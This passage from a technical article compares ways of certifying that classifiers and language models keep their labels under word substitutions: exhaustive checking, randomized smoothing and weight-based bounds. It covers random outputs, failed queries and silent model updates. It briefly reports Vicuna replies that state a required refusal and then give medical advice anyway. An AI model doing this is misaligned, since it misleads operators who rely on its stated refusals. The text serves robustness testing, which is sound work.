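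A guarantee for the deployed classifier doesn't carry over to the smoothed classifier either. The deployed classifier may return "positive" on every permitted text but "negative" when most of the words are missing. If random masking removes most of the words, the smoothed classifier would then label even the original review negative.

The notation makes this distinction easy to miss. Ye and colleagues' main theorem limits how far the smoothed vote can move, but the proposition that follows it states the conclusion for f, their symbol for the base classifier. Taken literally, the proposition is false, as the review with one odd text shows. A tester can say only that the deployed classifier gives most random alterations of the text the same label.

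For a language model, the difference can be larger still. Wang and colleagues calculate the CluCERT radius for a vote over shortened and altered versions of the text, although their paper's title refers to certifying the robustness of language models. The radius doesn't apply to the single answer someone gets from the model alone after typing the full review into the chat window.

### Answers that vary or go missing

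A level-by-level check needs repeatable answers, but a language model's output is often partly random. Casadio and colleagues queried Vicuna through a hosted service and got two different answers to the same prompt. If the label can vary, it can flip on the original text with no words replaced, and d* as defined so far would be 0.

A tester can fix the definition by defining a text's label as the answer the model gives most often. But then one query per text isn't enough. If a service gives a stray answer once in 1,000 queries, a single pass through the 76,400 texts at levels 1 and 2, again with 20 words and 20 substitutes, would produce about 76 apparent flips even if every text's usual label matched the original's.

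A single query can also miss a real change of label. If a text's usual label has changed, the chance that m independent queries all return the old label is at most 1 in 2^m. To keep the total risk of missing such a text below 1 percent, the tester needs 23 matching answers for each text, or almost 1.8 million queries in all, and even then L = 3 is no longer certain.

Smoothing handles random answers better because it already uses vote shares. Copies that an attack leaves unchanged get each answer with the same probability as before, so the bounds for random synonyms and masking still hold. This requires the answers to be independent and their probabilities to stay fixed. A service that stores its first answer to a text and returns it again would break independence.

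In Casadio and colleagues' test, about 40 percent of the replies were empty because of service errors, and they left these out of the results. A tester checking a level can't leave out any text, because it would then be untested. If 40 percent of queries fail at random, the tester needs about 127,000 attempts to get answers for all 76,400 texts.

With smoothing, the result can depend on how the tester treats empty replies. In the earlier masking example, with a 50-word text and five words kept, suppose 600 of 1,000 copies get the label "negative" and 400 get no reply. If the failures have nothing to do with the texts, the tester can ignore them, and 600 unanimous answers certify six changes. But if the service rejects certain words, the failures depend on the text and count as answers too. Counting the 400 as votes against "negative" leaves it with 60 percent. One changed word can affect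 10 percent of the copies, so the tester can't certify even one change.

The tester also needs a rule for turning a written reply into a label. Casadio and colleagues asked Vicuna to refuse medical questions with a fixed sentence. Some replies contained the refusal and then gave medical advice. A program that looks only for the refusal would count these replies as correct, so a certificate based on it would not guarantee that the model withholds advice. The prompt and the rule for reading replies are therefore part of the classifier being certified.

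### Updates during the test

An operator can replace a hosted model without telling its users, and a bound computed across the switch can be false for both versions. Suppose the old version flips on one two-word change and the new version flips on one single-word change. A tester clears level 1 on the old version and, after the switch, level 2 on the new one. Every answer matches the original label, so the tester reports L = 3, but d* is 2 for the old version and 1 for the new one.

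Rate limits make an update during the test more likely because they lengthen the test. At one query per second, levels 1 and 2 take 21 hours, and the first three levels take 106 days. A smoothing test with 5,000 samples takes less than an hour and a half, so an update is less likely to interrupt it, but one that does can still make the certified number of replacements too high. For example, if the old version gives the leading label every vote, the new version gives it 80 percent, and the switch comes halfway through, the combined vote is 90 percent. With SAFER's bound and an overlap of 0.9, that certifies four replacements, although the new version's own vote supports only three.

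Repeating some earlier queries at the end of the test can reveal an update to the model, but matching answers don't rule one out, because the versions may differ only on other texts. A fixed version number helps if the operator never changes the model under that number, but an outside tester has to trust the operator on this. The certificate doesn't apply to a changed model, even if the service keeps its name.

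### The guarantees compared

The table lists each approach's guarantee when the answers are repeatable and the model stays the same. The masking guarantee uses the safe version of the bound, with β set to 1.

| Approach | Classifier covered | Changes covered | Certainty | Effect of more queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for a flip | Deployed | The one altered text that flips, which gives U | Certain | May lower U, but can't raise L unless the search covers whole levels |
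| Checking every text, level by level | Deployed | All listed substitutes at the editable positions, up to the last cleared level | Certain | Close the gap completely, at a rapidly rising cost |
| Random synonyms (SAFER) | Smoothed | Listed synonyms, in a certified number of words or in all of them | Stated error probability | Reduce the sampling error, but the gap can remain |
| Random masking (RanMASK) | Smoothed | Any replacements, up to a certified number of words | Stated error probability | Reduce the sampling error, but the gap can remain |
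| Random deletion (CERT-ED) | Smoothed | Any mix of replacements, insertions and deletions, up to a certified number | Stated error probability | Reduce the sampling error, but the gap can remain |
| Ranges computed from the weights | The network with those weights | All listed substitutes, or up to a set number of them | Certain | None, but splitting the substitution set can narrow the gap |
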